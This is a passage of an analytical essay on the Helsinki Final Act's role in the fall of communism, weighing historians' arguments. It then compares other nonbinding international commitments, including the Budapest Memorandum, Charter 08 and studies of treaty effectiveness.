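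Some Soviet officials seem to have hoped from the start that the conference would lead to reform. Anatoly Kovalev, who led the Soviet delegation in Geneva, saw it as a way to "humanize the socialist system". Yuri Andropov apparently hoped that the clauses on freer movement would push the country towards reform, but he thought Soviet society would not be ready for at least ten years, and he spent much of that time jailing people who wanted reform sooner. These accounts rest partly on later recollections, and after 1991 former officials had good reason to remember themselves as reformers.

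Thomas's 2005 article and Sarah Snyder's 2011 book on human-rights activism also stress the role of Gorbachev's circle. Yuliya von Saal examined that circle most closely in *KSZE-Prozess und Perestroika in der Sowjetunion* (2014), using unpublished Moscow documents, memoirs and interviews. She argues that the Kremlin underestimated the Final Act's human-rights provisions, and that the leaders at first controlled the liberalisation, but it later gained its own momentum.

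Gottfried Niedhart, a German historian of détente, was the main critic in the H-Diplo roundtable. He asks whether Gorbachev was thinking of Helsinki when he signed the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and points out that the talks on German unification became "a matter of cash", because West Germany had money and the Soviet Union needed it. There is good evidence that the Final Act influenced radio, travel and prisoners, but only thin evidence that it influenced the decisions to give up Eastern Europe.

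### Prisoners for a conference

At the Vienna review meeting, which opened in November 1986, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, proposed that the CSCE hold a conference on human rights in Moscow. Western governments were sceptical. The United States and Britain in particular withheld their consent while they pressed Moscow to free more prisoners, let more people emigrate and stop jamming foreign radio broadcasts. They agreed in January 1989, as the meeting closed.

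This linkage was odd because Moscow made concessions in Vienna for the right to host a discussion of its own conduct, which was worth little except as a sign of acceptance. At Madrid, it had at least got a disarmament conference in return. The Vienna episode fits Thomas's assumption about acceptance unusually well.

The bargain's effect is harder to judge. Gorbachev wanted to free prisoners for his own reasons, so the Western conditions may have sped up releases that were coming anyway. Without the CSCE, Western governments could have attached the same demands to summits or trade, but they would not have had a meeting that could end only with the consent of every participant, including Moscow's critics.

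### The Polish round table

In Poland, human-rights activism had a more direct effect. The government and the opposition held round-table talks in early 1989, and the partly free election they agreed on led to the Soviet bloc's first government headed by a non-communist. Robert Brier, in *Human Rights and the End of the Cold War* (2021), argues that the opposition's leaders could speak for their side at the talks because they had become human-rights icons. Western aid, mostly American, had also helped their movement survive the 1980s. Western governments had pressed Poland to reform and offered incentives to do so. Poland freed its political prisoners in September 1986, and the United States lifted its last sanctions the following February.

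But Brier's subject is human-rights activism, which is much broader than the Final Act. Lech Wałęsa, the leader of Solidarity, owed his standing to a shipyard strike, and KOR had formed because the police beat workers. Brier also compares the West's response to martial law in 1981 with its behaviour later in the decade, and concludes that activists had to bring about Western policy, largely during the 1980s, because it did not follow automatically from the human-rights boom of the 1970s. On this account, signing the Final Act in 1975 was at most a beginning and could easily have led nowhere.

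### Debt and demoralised elites

According to the historian Stephen Kotkin in *Uncivil Society* (2009), Poland's leaders negotiated with the opposition because they wanted its help to push through painful economic measures, but discovered that they had capitulated instead. "Uncivil society" is Kotkin's name for the party bosses, propagandists, secret policemen and officers who ran the Eastern bloc. In an extract from the book in Far Outliers' *1989* (2023), he argues that analysts looking for the causes of 1989 should have focused on this group rather than on the opposition. He thinks the focus on opposition "falls into the realm of fiction" except in Poland and, to some extent, Hungary.

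Kotkin summarised his explanation in an interview with Princeton University. Communist governments justified their rule by claiming that communism was superior to capitalism, but by the 1980s it had plainly lost that contest. Around 1970 Poland and East Germany had started borrowing Western currency to buy technology, expecting to repay the loans from exports. They had little that the West wanted, so they took new loans to repay the old ones. Officials stopped believing that history was on their side. Gorbachev then announced that Eastern Europe was on its own, and crowds set off what Kotkin calls a political bank run.

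He argues against crediting the dissidents because the intellectuals who were heroic in 1989 had been just as heroic in 1979 and 1985, when nothing collapsed. This is a fair point, but the same objection applies to debt. Poland could not pay its Western creditors in 1981, and its government responded by declaring martial law and staying in power for another seven years. The difference by 1989 was that Soviet policy had changed.

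Timothy Garton Ash, who stood in many of the crowds that year, reviewed Kotkin's book in The New York Review of Books. He objects that states can live with large debts for a long time, and that East Germany could have survived for years if the Soviet Union had been willing to support it. He also rejects the idea that the crowds had no leaders. In Prague 300,000 people chanted for Václav Havel to become president, and Civic Forum, a movement hardly anyone had heard of a week earlier, helped to organise a general strike. Havel was famous because of Charter 77 and his time in prison. This connects Helsinki to the Czechoslovak revolution, although Charter 77 had relied mainly on the UN covenants.

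### The decision not to use force

Nearly every explanation of 1989 depends on Gorbachev's refusal to send in troops. The Harvard historian Mark Kramer dates that decision later than most people do, in a short book summarised in the Davis Center's *Collapse of a Military Alliance*. Until 1988 Gorbachev described the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, much as Brezhnev had. In March 1989 a secret memorandum reinterpreted the alliance's duties so that they no longer covered unrest inside a member state. Gorbachev then got the Politburo and the Defence Council to agree, well before any crisis, that Soviet forces would not rescue a collapsing communist government.

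Gorbachev kept to it. In August 1989 Mieczysław Rakowski, the last leader of Poland's communist party, wrote in his diary that Gorbachev had told him a new version of martial law was impossible. The East German and Romanian leaders were horrified to learn that Soviet troops might not come.

The signatories of the Final Act had already ruled out such interventions in 1975, when they promised one another not to use force. Moscow kept the option open for thirteen more years, so the promise alone clearly did not remove it. One of Kramer's reviewers, Gudrun Persson, identifies the failing Soviet economy and the search for arms agreements as Gorbachev's main motives. Another, Michael De Groot, thinks debt and the cost of subsidising allies narrowed Gorbachev's options whatever he intended. Garton Ash similarly argues that Gorbachev believed modernising the Soviet Union required large-scale cooperation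 with West Germany and other Western countries, and would not risk that cooperation to prop up East Germany.

The Final Act might have had an indirect influence here. Gorbachev must have expected that he would lose Western cooperation if there was bloodshed. Brezhnev had less reason to expect this when he invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, and Western diplomats still met in Helsinki four years later to plan the conference he wanted. By 1989 communist governments had been through three review meetings at which Western delegates complained about human rights, and they had seen American sanctions after martial law in Poland. Either experience could have made them expect worse consequences from using force, and it is hard to separate their effects.

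### Nationalism and American pressure

The revolutions in Eastern Europe did not by themselves dissolve the Soviet Union. On 9 November 1989, the day the Berlin Wall opened, the Politburo did not discuss Germany. It heard a report from the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, on preparations for secession in the Baltic republics. "I smell an overall collapse," he said. Kramer's research, as Garton Ash describes it, shows that change spread mainly from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe from 1986 to 1988, but mostly in the other direction in 1990 and 1991, as the Baltic republics, Ukraine and eventually Russia itself followed the East European example.

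Helsinki seems to explain even less of the final stage of the Soviet collapse. Vladislav Zubok's *Collapse*, which American Affairs reviewed, centres on the 1991 struggle between Gorbachev's Soviet government and Boris Yeltsin's Russian one. Zubok suggests that well-placed officials who were taking state property for themselves may have seen it as compensation for not defending the state by force.

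Some former Helsinki monitors became leaders of the new states. Zviad Gamsakhurdia, a founder of the Georgian group, was Georgia's first president, and Levko Lukyanenko, a founder of the Ukrainian group, drafted Ukraine's declaration of independence. But both had been nationalists well before 1975, and the Final Act gave them a new way to pursue that cause.

Conservatives often credit Ronald Reagan. Francis Sempa, who reviewed Morgan's book for the Russell Kirk Center, complains that it leaves out the American arms build-up, aid to the Afghan rebels and to Solidarity, and the use of cheap oil to squeeze the Soviet budget. He argues that "geopolitics, not the Final Act" decided the outcome. These policies may well have added to the economic strain, but they explain less about 1989, when Washington was extremely cautious. President George H. W. Bush personally urged General Jaruzelski, who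 had imposed martial law, to run for the Polish presidency. Garton Ash thinks this restraint helped, because nobody in Moscow could plausibly say the Americans were stirring up Eastern Europe.

### How much historians claim

In *Heresy from Lesser Voices*, a review of Morgan's book, Preston defends a strong version of the Helsinki effect. He draws a "more or less straight line" from Brezhnev's signature to Gorbachev's reforms and the end of the Soviet Union. He argues that the Kremlin would have imprisoned dissidents before Helsinki, but that doing so after 1975 would have meant destroying the Helsinki system. Yet the Soviet authorities did imprison dissidents after 1975, and the CSCE kept meeting. Preston also finds it difficult to imagine Gorbachev's rise without Helsinki. But Gorbachev could plausibly have risen without it, because three elderly Soviet leaders had died in less than two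 and a half years and the Politburo wanted a younger one.

Morgan, who is more careful than his admirer, writes that the Final Act "did not cause the end of the Cold War". He argues that it helped persuade some communist leaders to relax their controls and later supplied the principles of the peace settlement. In his reply in the H-Diplo roundtable, he concedes that Gorbachev "might well have implemented the same policies" without the CSCE, but maintains that the agreement affected how, and how fast, the Soviet bloc unravelled.

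Morgan also shows that Soviet leaders understood the risk they were taking, contrary to the popular view that they failed to see it. Communist officials worried about "ideological subversion" before the negotiations began. They still made concession after concession because Brezhnev badly wanted the conference and because they expected the principle of sovereignty to protect them from the results. This fits only the weaker form of Thomas's first premise.

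Zubok, who introduced the roundtable, is its sharpest sceptic. He coined "Helsinkiphilia" to describe the fashion among theorists for explaining the end of the Cold War by ideas and norms. Having grown up under what he calls a "hollow ideocracy", he particularly doubts that private human-rights activists brought it down. He calls Gorbachev's leadership "the strangest accident in Soviet history" and blames the rapid collapse on Gorbachev's botched reforms.

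Zubok adds that China's communist leaders rejected the principles of Helsinki and are still in power. But China differed in many other ways, which weakens the comparison. Its leaders, for example, were willing to shoot demonstrators in 1989 and did not depend on a foreign army. Zubok's better argument is that Brezhnev and his circle thought of themselves as Europeans and wanted a place among the European powers. If so, the desire for Western acceptance that gave the Final Act its force existed before the Act was signed.

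Samuel Moyn argues in *The Last Utopia* (2010) that human rights became a popular cause in the 1970s because people had lost faith in grander projects, such as reforming socialism. Activists took up the cause at about the same time in many countries, including some with no connection to the CSCE. The Final Act may therefore get credit for a change in political language that would have reached Eastern Europe without it.

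In *Human Rights as Myth and History*, Richardson-Little (2015) accepts that the language of human rights united dissidents, but he rejects the story of 1989 as a mass moral awakening, partly because communist governments had used the same language to justify dictatorship. Commentators applied that story to the Arab Spring of 2011 and expected human rights to prevail again. In Egypt, however, the army restored military rule and justified it as a defence of human rights.

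*The Cold War and human rights* (2010), a chapter in a Cambridge history of the period, takes a moderate position between these. It argues that the end of the Cold War makes no sense without "some reference" to human-rights ideas, because winning people over to one idea of rights strengthened one system and weakened the other. That seems right, but the argument concerns ideas over forty years, and the Final Act was one of many documents that expressed them.

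### Albania and Romania

Communist rule also ended in Albania, which had not signed the Final Act, and this suggests that the Act was not essential. Albania had left the Warsaw Pact in 1968, so Gorbachev had no troops there to hold back, and its 1976 constitution forbade borrowing from capitalist countries. Its communists gave up their monopoly of power after student protests in December 1990, before the country joined the CSCE in June 1991, and lost an election in March 1992.

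Albania shows that a communist regime could fall without the Final Act, Western debt or the loss of a Soviet guarantee. Its economy was ruined, and neighbouring governments had already fallen. But Albania was the last country in the region to change, so its case provides little evidence of what made the first regimes fall.

Romania signed the Final Act, but little organised dissent followed. The writer Paul Goma tried to start a movement like Charter 77 in 1977 and gathered about 200 signatures before the authorities drove him into exile. Niedhart reasonably asks whether the Final Act influenced the thinking of Romania's ruler, Nicolae Ceauşescu, at all. By the spring of 1989 Ceauşescu had paid off nearly all of the country's foreign debt, causing its people terrible hardship. That December crowds rose against him anyway, the army changed sides, and more than a thousand people died.

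Perhaps an experienced opposition determined whether communist rule ended through negotiation or bloodshed. The governments of Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia had opposition figures to negotiate with, while Romania's did not. That would fit the modest version of Thomas's thesis, that the Final Act made the end less violent. But East Germany and Bulgaria changed peacefully despite weak oppositions, so the pattern isn't very strong.

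### Europe without the Final Act

The table gives a best guess at what would have changed if the Geneva negotiations had broken down in 1975 and everything else had stayed the same. In this scenario, the UN covenants still come into force in 1976, the Jackson–Vanik amendment still ties American trade to emigration, Polish workers still strike, Eastern Europe still borrows, and the Politburo still chooses Gorbachev.

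| Event | Probable course without the Final Act |
|---|---|
| Moscow Helsinki Group, 1976 | No such group; activists go on writing to the UN and getting no answer |
| KOR, 1976, and Solidarity, 1980 | Little change |
| Charter 77 | Probably still appears, perhaps later and with fewer signatures, since there is no Belgrade meeting |
| Western pressure, 1977–83 | Less regular; no review meetings and no Helsinki Watch |
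| Freed prisoners and an end to jamming, 1986–88 | Mostly happens, with more resistance from hardliners |
| Soviet decision against using force, March 1989 | Probably the same |
| Polish round table and the revolutions of 1989 | Probably the same, though not to the day |
| Charter of Paris, 1990 | A slower and different settlement |
| End of the Soviet Union, 1991 | Probably the same |

The decision not to use force is the entry most open to dispute, and every entry below it depends on it. Even a small effect on that decision would matter more than everything the Final Act did for dissidents. On 9 October 1989 the East German authorities had 8,000 police, soldiers and secret policemen ready in Leipzig, and told hospitals to prepare beds. If fifteen years of argument about human rights reduced the chance of a massacre that autumn by even five percentage points, that would be a large effect.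 The five points are only an illustration, since nothing in the records of the March decision links it to the Final Act.

The evidence is firmer for the Charter of Paris, which Morgan shows drew directly on the 1975 Final Act. The Final Act had taken nearly three years to negotiate, but diplomats drafted the Charter over the summer of 1990. John Maresca, who headed the American delegation, recalled "broad agreement about the basic underlying concepts". Without the Final Act, the diplomats would have had no agreed text to build on and no forum that included both superpowers, the neutral states and both Germanies.

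Without the Final Act, many private lives would also have gone differently. Morgan partly credits it for East Germany's decision in 1984 to let tens of thousands of people emigrate. A billion-mark loan from West German banks the year before probably helped, but applicants could also point to a published promise that their own government had signed.

### Russia takes back the promise

The human-rights conference that Shevardnadze had proposed met in Moscow in September and October 1991. The participating states settled the old conflict between Principles VI and VII by declaring "categorically and irrevocably" that their human-rights commitments were matters of legitimate concern to all of them, and not exclusively internal affairs (quoted in Bond 2025, *The Helsinki Final Act at 50*). Oscar Schachter had argued in 1977 that signing the Final Act implied this, and the Soviet Union had now agreed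 to it in writing. The Soviet Union dissolved within three months, and Russia inherited the commitment.

Moscow had "irrevocably" accepted that human rights were not solely an internal affair, but it kept to that position for about fifteen years. In November 2000, during Vladimir Putin's first year as president, Russia blocked the final declaration of the OSCE's ministerial meeting. A small OSCE mission had helped to broker the end of the first Chechen war in 1996, but Putin's government obstructed the mission's work during the second war, and it closed. At Munich in 2007, Putin called the OSCE a "vulgar instrument" of other countries' foreign policy and returned to the position that its work on human rights and democracy was interference in internal affairs. Bond writes that Putin has now violated all ten of the Helsinki principles.

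The Moscow Helsinki Group went through the same cycle. The KGB took six years to close it, and activists refounded it in 1989. Lyudmila Alexeyeva, one of the original eleven members, chaired it from 1996 until she died in 2018. In 2012 it gave up foreign funding to escape a new law on "foreign agents". Such laws are part of what Thomas calls the reverse boomerang. On 25 January 2023, about five weeks after the Justice Ministry sued, a Moscow court ordered the group to dissolve, officially because it had worked outside Moscow, the city where it was registered.

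In terms of the spiral model, Russia reached prescriptive status and then went back to denial. Putin's government had stopped wanting the approval on which entrapment depends. A legally binding commitment would probably not have prevented this. Russia ratified the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty with its own court, in 1998 and left it in 2022 after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

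Human rights fared much better in most of the former communist countries to Russia's west. Kotkin attributes their lasting change mainly to the prospect of joining the European Union, which required the rule of law and democracy of new members. This was linkage with a much larger reward than the CSCE could offer. Bond credits the OSCE with helping the transition through its missions and election observers.

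Bond blames the West as well as Russia for the OSCE's decline. Western governments wanted its missions in the former communist countries, but kept it out of Northern Ireland. NATO's intervention in Kosovo in 1999 "hardly respected the Helsinki principles", even if it was morally justified. The European Union also supported closing the missions in Estonia and Latvia in 2001, which helped Moscow argue that the organisation had one standard for the East and another for the West.

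The OSCE now has 57 participating states and still takes nearly all its decisions by consensus. At its ministerial meeting in December 2024, the states could agree only on four senior appointments and the date and place of the next meeting. Money is also a problem. In November 2026, Russia's envoy claimed that both Russia and the United States opposed a larger budget, according to *Russia, US Oppose Increasing OSCE's Budget* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The states did adopt a 2027 budget later that month, according to the OSCE (2026).

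The OSCE's 57 states also had to agree unanimously on a country to chair the organisation in 2027. Euronews' *OSCE set to elect its presidency amid war and mistrust* (2026) named Azerbaijan as a possible compromise. Only 20 states sent a foreign minister to the ministerial meeting in Lugano in early December, and the states still had not agreed on a chair when the last day began, according to Observador's *OSCE está em crise e futuro depende de Rússia e EUA* (2026). The meeting ended on 4 December with a call to maintain the organisation's "ability to act".

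## How other nonbinding commitments have fared

Governments make nonbinding promises all the time, and historians write about very few of them. They write about the Helsinki Final Act because communist rule collapsed fourteen years after it was signed. Even if the Act sped up that collapse, a case that became famous for what followed it is a poor guide to how often such promises matter.

### The selection problem

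Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, built the first databases of U.S. nonbinding agreements. They gathered more than 3,000 agreements by collecting published texts, filing freedom-of-information requests with more than twenty federal agencies, and suing three departments for records.

If none of the 3,000 commitments had any effect, but one in 500 happened to precede a political upheaval in one of the countries involved, six of them would look like Helsinki. Historians would study those six, find activists and officials who had quoted the text, and have no particular reason to look at the other 2,994.

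This exaggerates the problem, because most of the formal agreements in the databases cover technical cooperation between regulators, such as exchanging information about company mergers. Nobody expects agreements like these to bring down a government. A fair comparison would use promises about how a government will treat its own citizens or its neighbours, and no one has a complete list of those.

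The most common result of a nonbinding commitment may well be that little changes, but such cases are easier to forget than successes or spectacular failures. In 2010 the members of the World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code to discourage rich countries from drawing doctors and nurses away from poor ones. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports that four years later, most of the well-placed people consulted in four rich countries said the code had led to no significant change in policy or regulation. An earlier round of the same research, eleven months after the code's adoption, had found almost the same thing.

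Even a well-documented case does not establish what caused a country to change its conduct. Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, argues that someone studying a single country has virtually no way to tell whether the cause was a commitment, a new regime, a civil war or economic change. Her claim is a little too strong, since Politburo minutes and KGB memoranda at least show what officials were worrying about. But the problem she identifies is a good reason to look at other cases, and then at statistics.

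The four cases below differ in what the governments promised, who could hold them to it, and how the promises turned out. They are not a random sample, so they can't show what share of promises succeed.

### The Universal Declaration becomes law

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 10 December 1948. Its some thirty articles set out rights ranging from freedom from torture to free primary education. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain worked together to keep it from being legally binding, as Richardson-Little and colleagues recount. Soviet criticism of the first draft helped add sections on non-discrimination, social rights and the equality of women. But the Soviet Union could not get the right of peoples to self-determination included, and it abstained from the vote, along with Ukraine, Belarus, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Yugoslavia, Saudi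 Arabia and South Africa.

Anyone could cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but no institution was responsible for checking whether governments observed it. The UN Commission on Human Rights had decided in 1947 that it had no power to act on complaints.

Turning the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into treaties took 28 years. Canada, Belgium and the United States tried to remove economic and social rights from the draft. John Humphrey, the Canadian who ran the UN's human-rights division, warned that this would give the Soviet Union a propaganda victory and that including those rights was in effect a promise to poorer countries. The UN split the draft into two covenants. By then, newly independent countries were joining the UN, and together with the Soviet bloc they secured an article on self-determination, which the 1948 Declaration had lacked. The UN adopted both covenants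 in 1966, but they did not come into force until 1976, when enough governments had ratified them.

The coalition that finished the work was therefore quite different from the one that began it. The delay seems to have helped, because some governments that were unwilling to be bound in 1948 had reasons to want binding texts by the 1960s. The Declaration gave them a draft to start from. The covenant on civil and political rights also came with a monitoring committee, which the Declaration lacked. The Charter 77 signatories based most of their legal case on the two covenants.

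Nonbinding commitments can become binding much faster when fewer governments are involved and the subject is less sensitive. Bradley and colleagues cite the 1988 and 1992 ministerial declarations on the Baltic Sea, which prepared the way for a binding convention on its environment in 1992. In Basket II of the Final Act itself, the signatories promised to cooperate in monitoring air pollution that crosses borders. Most of them signed a treaty on the subject in 1979, but they never turned Principle VII into a treaty.

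Courts can also harden a promise that its makers took care to leave soft. In the Paris Agreement on climate change of 2015, a key passage on emission targets has "should" where it might have had "shall", and the Obama administration insisted on keeping the targets nonbinding because the Senate would not have approved them. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that governments are not entirely free in choosing their targets, and that they must make a serious effort to meet the ones they set. (The Court's advice is itself not binding.)

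### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads, and in return the United States, Britain and Russia signed a memorandum with it in Budapest on 5 December 1994, during a CSCE summit. They promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, to refrain from force and economic coercion against it, and to seek help for it from the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons. They also promised to consult if questions arose. Two of these promises refer by name to the principles of the Final Act.

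Only the four governments could invoke the memorandum, and it created no body to check on them. It was weak because nobody had promised to defend Ukraine. Monitoring would have helped little, since an army crossing a border is easy to see. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" would have suggested military help of the kind NATO members owe one another, but the Ukrainian and Russian versions use a word that means "guarantees".

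The memorandum's legal status is still disputed. In 2013 the United States described a parallel memorandum with Belarus as not legally binding. Ukraine treats its own as a treaty and registered it with the UN in 2014, which the Helsinki signatories had ruled out for the Final Act. Registration doesn't settle whether an agreement is binding, and Bradley and colleagues explain that lawyers have no agreed test. Some ask what the parties intended, while others look at the text, subject and context. Governments can also leave the same negotiation with different views. Washington regarded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as nonbinding, while Tehran insisted that it was binding.

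Ukraine had sent the last of its warheads to Russia by June 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. President Putin suggested in March 2014 that the revolution in Kyiv had produced a new state, and that Russia had promised this state nothing. That month, the Russian foreign minister refused to join a meeting for the promised consultations. Shortly before the 2022 invasion, President Zelensky said that Ukraine had asked for consultations three times since 2014 without success.

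The memorandum's legal force was uncertain, but the UN Charter and a 1997 friendship treaty legally bound Russia to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia broke all three commitments. A clearer treaty would probably have made little difference unless it had obliged another country to fight for Ukraine.

The order in which the two sides had to act mattered more. Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons within two years and could not reverse this, whereas Russia had to respect Ukraine's borders indefinitely. Critics of Helsinki had complained about the same sort of bargain in 1975. A researcher counting kept promises in 2013, nineteen years after the signing, would have listed the Budapest Memorandum as a success.

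### Charter 08

Charter 08 is the closest thing to a deliberate repetition of what Charter 77 did in Czechoslovakia. On 10 December 2008, the sixtieth anniversary of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, 303 Chinese writers, lawyers, scholars and others published a manifesto modeled on Charter 77 in name and form. They reminded the government that it had signed both UN human rights covenants and had written respect for human rights into the constitution in 2004. It had ratified the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, but had only signed the one on civil and political rights, in 1998, which made that commitment closer to a declaration of intent.

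Police detained the best-known drafter of Charter 08, the literary critic Liu Xiaobo, two days before its publication. On Christmas Day 2009 a court sentenced him to eleven years in prison for inciting subversion, citing the charter and some of his essays. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in custody in 2017. Despite censorship and police questioning, more than 10,000 people eventually signed the charter. They made up roughly one Chinese citizen in 130,000, whereas one Czechoslovak in 20,000 had signed Charter 77 after six months.

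Part of the difference lies in the demands. Charter 77 said it had no political programme and asked for a dialogue about laws already in force. Charter 08 called for a new constitution, the separation of powers, competitive elections and a federal republic. China's leaders had never promised any of that, so they could more easily treat the document as an attack on the state. But the Czechoslovak government also jailed Charter 77 signatories, even though their demands were more modest.

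Foreign governments also had much less to bargain with. They could raise Liu's case when the UN Human Rights Council reviewed China's record in February 2009, two months after his arrest, but Beijing wanted little from the meeting. The United States had stopped making annual decisions on Chinese trade under the Jackson–Vanik amendment a few years earlier, after Congress voted in 2000 to give China permanent normal trade terms. China, however, could put pressure on other governments. After a committee in Oslo gave Liu the Nobel Prize, China froze relations with Norway for six years. Relations resumed in 2016, when the Norwegian government said it would not support actions that undermined China's core interests.

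Dismissing Charter 77 as a failure in 1985 would have been a mistake, so it is perhaps too early to judge its successor, Charter 08. But Charter 08 is now almost eighteen years old, while communist rule in Prague collapsed before Charter 77 turned thirteen. China's rulers also have no foreign protector to lose, and they have studied the Soviet collapse closely.

### The Nuclear Security Summits

In April 2010 President Obama invited the leaders of 46 other countries to Washington to discuss how to keep highly enriched uranium and plutonium from terrorists. More summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Each produced a joint communiqué in general terms, but the organisers also encouraged each government to bring a specific promise of its own, which diplomats called a "house gift".

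These promises were unusually easy to check. Ukraine, for example, promised in 2010 to get rid of all its highly enriched uranium by the next summit, and the last of it left in March 2012, days before the leaders met in Seoul. No inspectorate verified such pledges, but governments reported on their own progress at the following summit, and private groups such as the Arms Control Association kept a tally. Obama said at the last meeting that countries had made about 260 commitments and carried out three quarters of them.

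Three quarters is a high rate, but it measures how many promises governments kept, not how much the promises changed. Each government chose its own promises, and presumably preferred ones it could keep. American officials had been removing uranium from foreign research reactors for years before 2010, often at American expense, so some of the promised shipments would have gone ahead anyway. The dates are more convincing evidence of an effect. When a government finishes a job in the weeks before its leader has to report on it, the meeting probably at least sped up the work.

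The nuclear security summits largely left military programmes alone, though these hold most of the world's weapons-usable material, and Russia stayed away from the last summit. But the summits did help strengthen binding law. In 2005 governments had adopted an amendment that tightened the main treaty on protecting nuclear material. The summits encouraged more of them to ratify it, and it came into force in May 2016.

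### What the studies of treaties found

Four cases are too few to test explanations, though they can suggest some. The large statistical studies all cover binding treaties, so they are only indirect evidence. If governments routinely ignore human-rights promises that are law, they seem unlikely to honour nonbinding ones out of respect for the text. But the promises might still work through activists, and one of the studies examines that possibility.

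Hathaway gathered data on 166 countries over nearly forty years, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified the relevant treaties behaved somewhat better than those that had not, but the difference disappeared once she controlled for wealth, war, democracy and other influences. She found no treaty whose ratification was reliably associated with better practices, and several where it was associated with worse ones, though full democracies were an exception. In a later article for general readers, she reported that countries in the convention against torture tortured about as much, on average, as other countries.

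She does not conclude that treaties cause abuse. Governments with bad records may be keener to ratify, and observers may learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified. She explains the pattern by arguing that ratifying is a way to take a public position. Where nobody checks compliance and critics reward the position, a government can relieve some of the pressure to change by ratifying. She adds that activists may still be able to use the treaty in the long run.

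Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) examine that second possibility in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World: The Paradox of Empty Promises*. They argue, much as Thomas does, that governments ratify treaties for show and campaigners then use those promises against them. They used annual reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International to score 153 states from 1976 to 1999 on a five-point scale, from systematic repression to almost none. Then they estimated how each state's score depended on how many of six major treaties it had ratified, how many international nongovernmental organisations (INGOs) its citizens belonged to, its past scores, and its wealth, trade, population and level of democracy.

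Treaty ratification was associated with slightly more repression and INGO membership with slightly less, but a government's past conduct was by far the best predictor of its later conduct. Higher scores on the scale mean less repression, and the model's coefficients are −0.069 for each treaty ratified, +0.0003 for each INGO membership, and +1.46 for each step up the scale in the past. A country would therefore need about 230 more INGO memberships to offset one treaty (0.069 ÷ 0.0003). Ratifying all six treaties comes to −0.41, less than a third the size of the coefficient for one step in past conduct.

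The result on treaties is also fragile: it stays negative but weakens when the model allows for changes that affected all countries in a given year. It is also unclear whether ratification encouraged repression or the governments were already getting worse. The result on INGOs is more encouraging for Thomas, but repressive governments stop their citizens from joining foreign organisations, so membership may be a sign of freedom as much as a cause of it.

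Beth Simmons reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), using statistics and case studies to argue that ratifying human rights treaties generally leads to better practices. She tried to separate the effect of ratifying from the reasons some governments ratify and others don't. In her account, the benefits come mainly through domestic politics, as citizens use a treaty in court and in campaigns. They are greatest in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships, because people there have both something to demand and some chance of getting it. On that reasoning, the Final Act should have had little effect on the Soviet Union in 1977 and more in 1988, which is roughly what happened.

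The broadest evidence comes from a team led by Steven Hoffman, who describes the work in an article for Democracy Without Borders. Over ten years, the team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. In a 2022 review, they pooled the results of the 82 better studies and found that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. For treaties on subjects such as human rights and the environment, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that showed promise.

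On its own, that finding would be discouraging for a text with no enforcement. But Hoffman's team also found that the successful treaties had worked through norms and socialisation rather than slow legal processes. If so, not being law weakens a nonbinding text less than it seems to, and the lack of enforcement is the more serious defect.

These studies might also miss a Helsinki effect. The average change across 150 countries can be close to zero even if a few of them changed a great deal. More important, Hathaway's study and Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's both hold a country's level of democracy constant. Thomas claims that a promise helped to replace dictatorships with democracies, which then repressed people less. When democracy is held constant, that improvement counts as an effect of democracy and not of the promise. The studies are therefore good evidence that signing rarely makes a repressive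 government gentler, but much weaker evidence about whether signing can help to remove one.

### Research on nonbinding texts

There is less direct research on nonbinding promises, and most of it concerns the environment. Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad (2006), in *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms*, compared efforts to clean up the North Sea, reduce air pollution and limit fishing subsidies. They found that governments agree to ambitious goals more readily when the text is not binding, and they thought the main reason was that nonbinding texts are more flexible. They gave less weight to two other reasons, that governments don't expect to pay for keeping the promise and that they can avoid a vote in parliament. This is some evidence against the idea that governments sign nonbinding texts only because the texts seem to require little of them.

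Soltvedt's *Soft Law, Solid Implementation?* traces how Norway responded to six recommendations of the Arctic Council, a forum of northern states that cannot make law. The article disputes the common assumption that members ignore the Council's recommendations because they lack legal status. Norway is a rich democracy with a capable civil service, so it is close to the easiest case for implementation.

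An agreement can also appear to work because of something else. *The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions* compares a UN agreement to limit air pollution, the Sofia Protocol, with a European Union directive that covered some of the same countries. The directive, which the EU could enforce, caused the reduction in emissions that had seemed to come from the protocol. The protocol is a treaty, and is "soft" only in that nobody enforces it. Crediting the Final Act for Charter 77 while overlooking the covenants risks a similar mistake.

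American officials acknowledged to Bradley and colleagues that avoiding binding agreements has drawbacks. A former government lawyer said that the United States preferred binding agreements when it wanted the other country "to pay attention to the agreement". A competition official described nonbinding ones as "trust-building exercises" that might later lead to something firmer. Nonbinding agreements are quick to make because Congress need not approve them, but they are also quick to leave. The Iran nuclear deal had far better verification than the Final Act, yet President Trump took the United States out of it in 2018, while international inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying.

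Legislatures occasionally pass laws to enforce nonbinding commitments. In 2002 a group of governments agreed on a nonbinding scheme to keep diamonds that finance wars off the market, and the U.S. Congress then banned imports of rough diamonds from outside the scheme.

### Experiments on climate pledges

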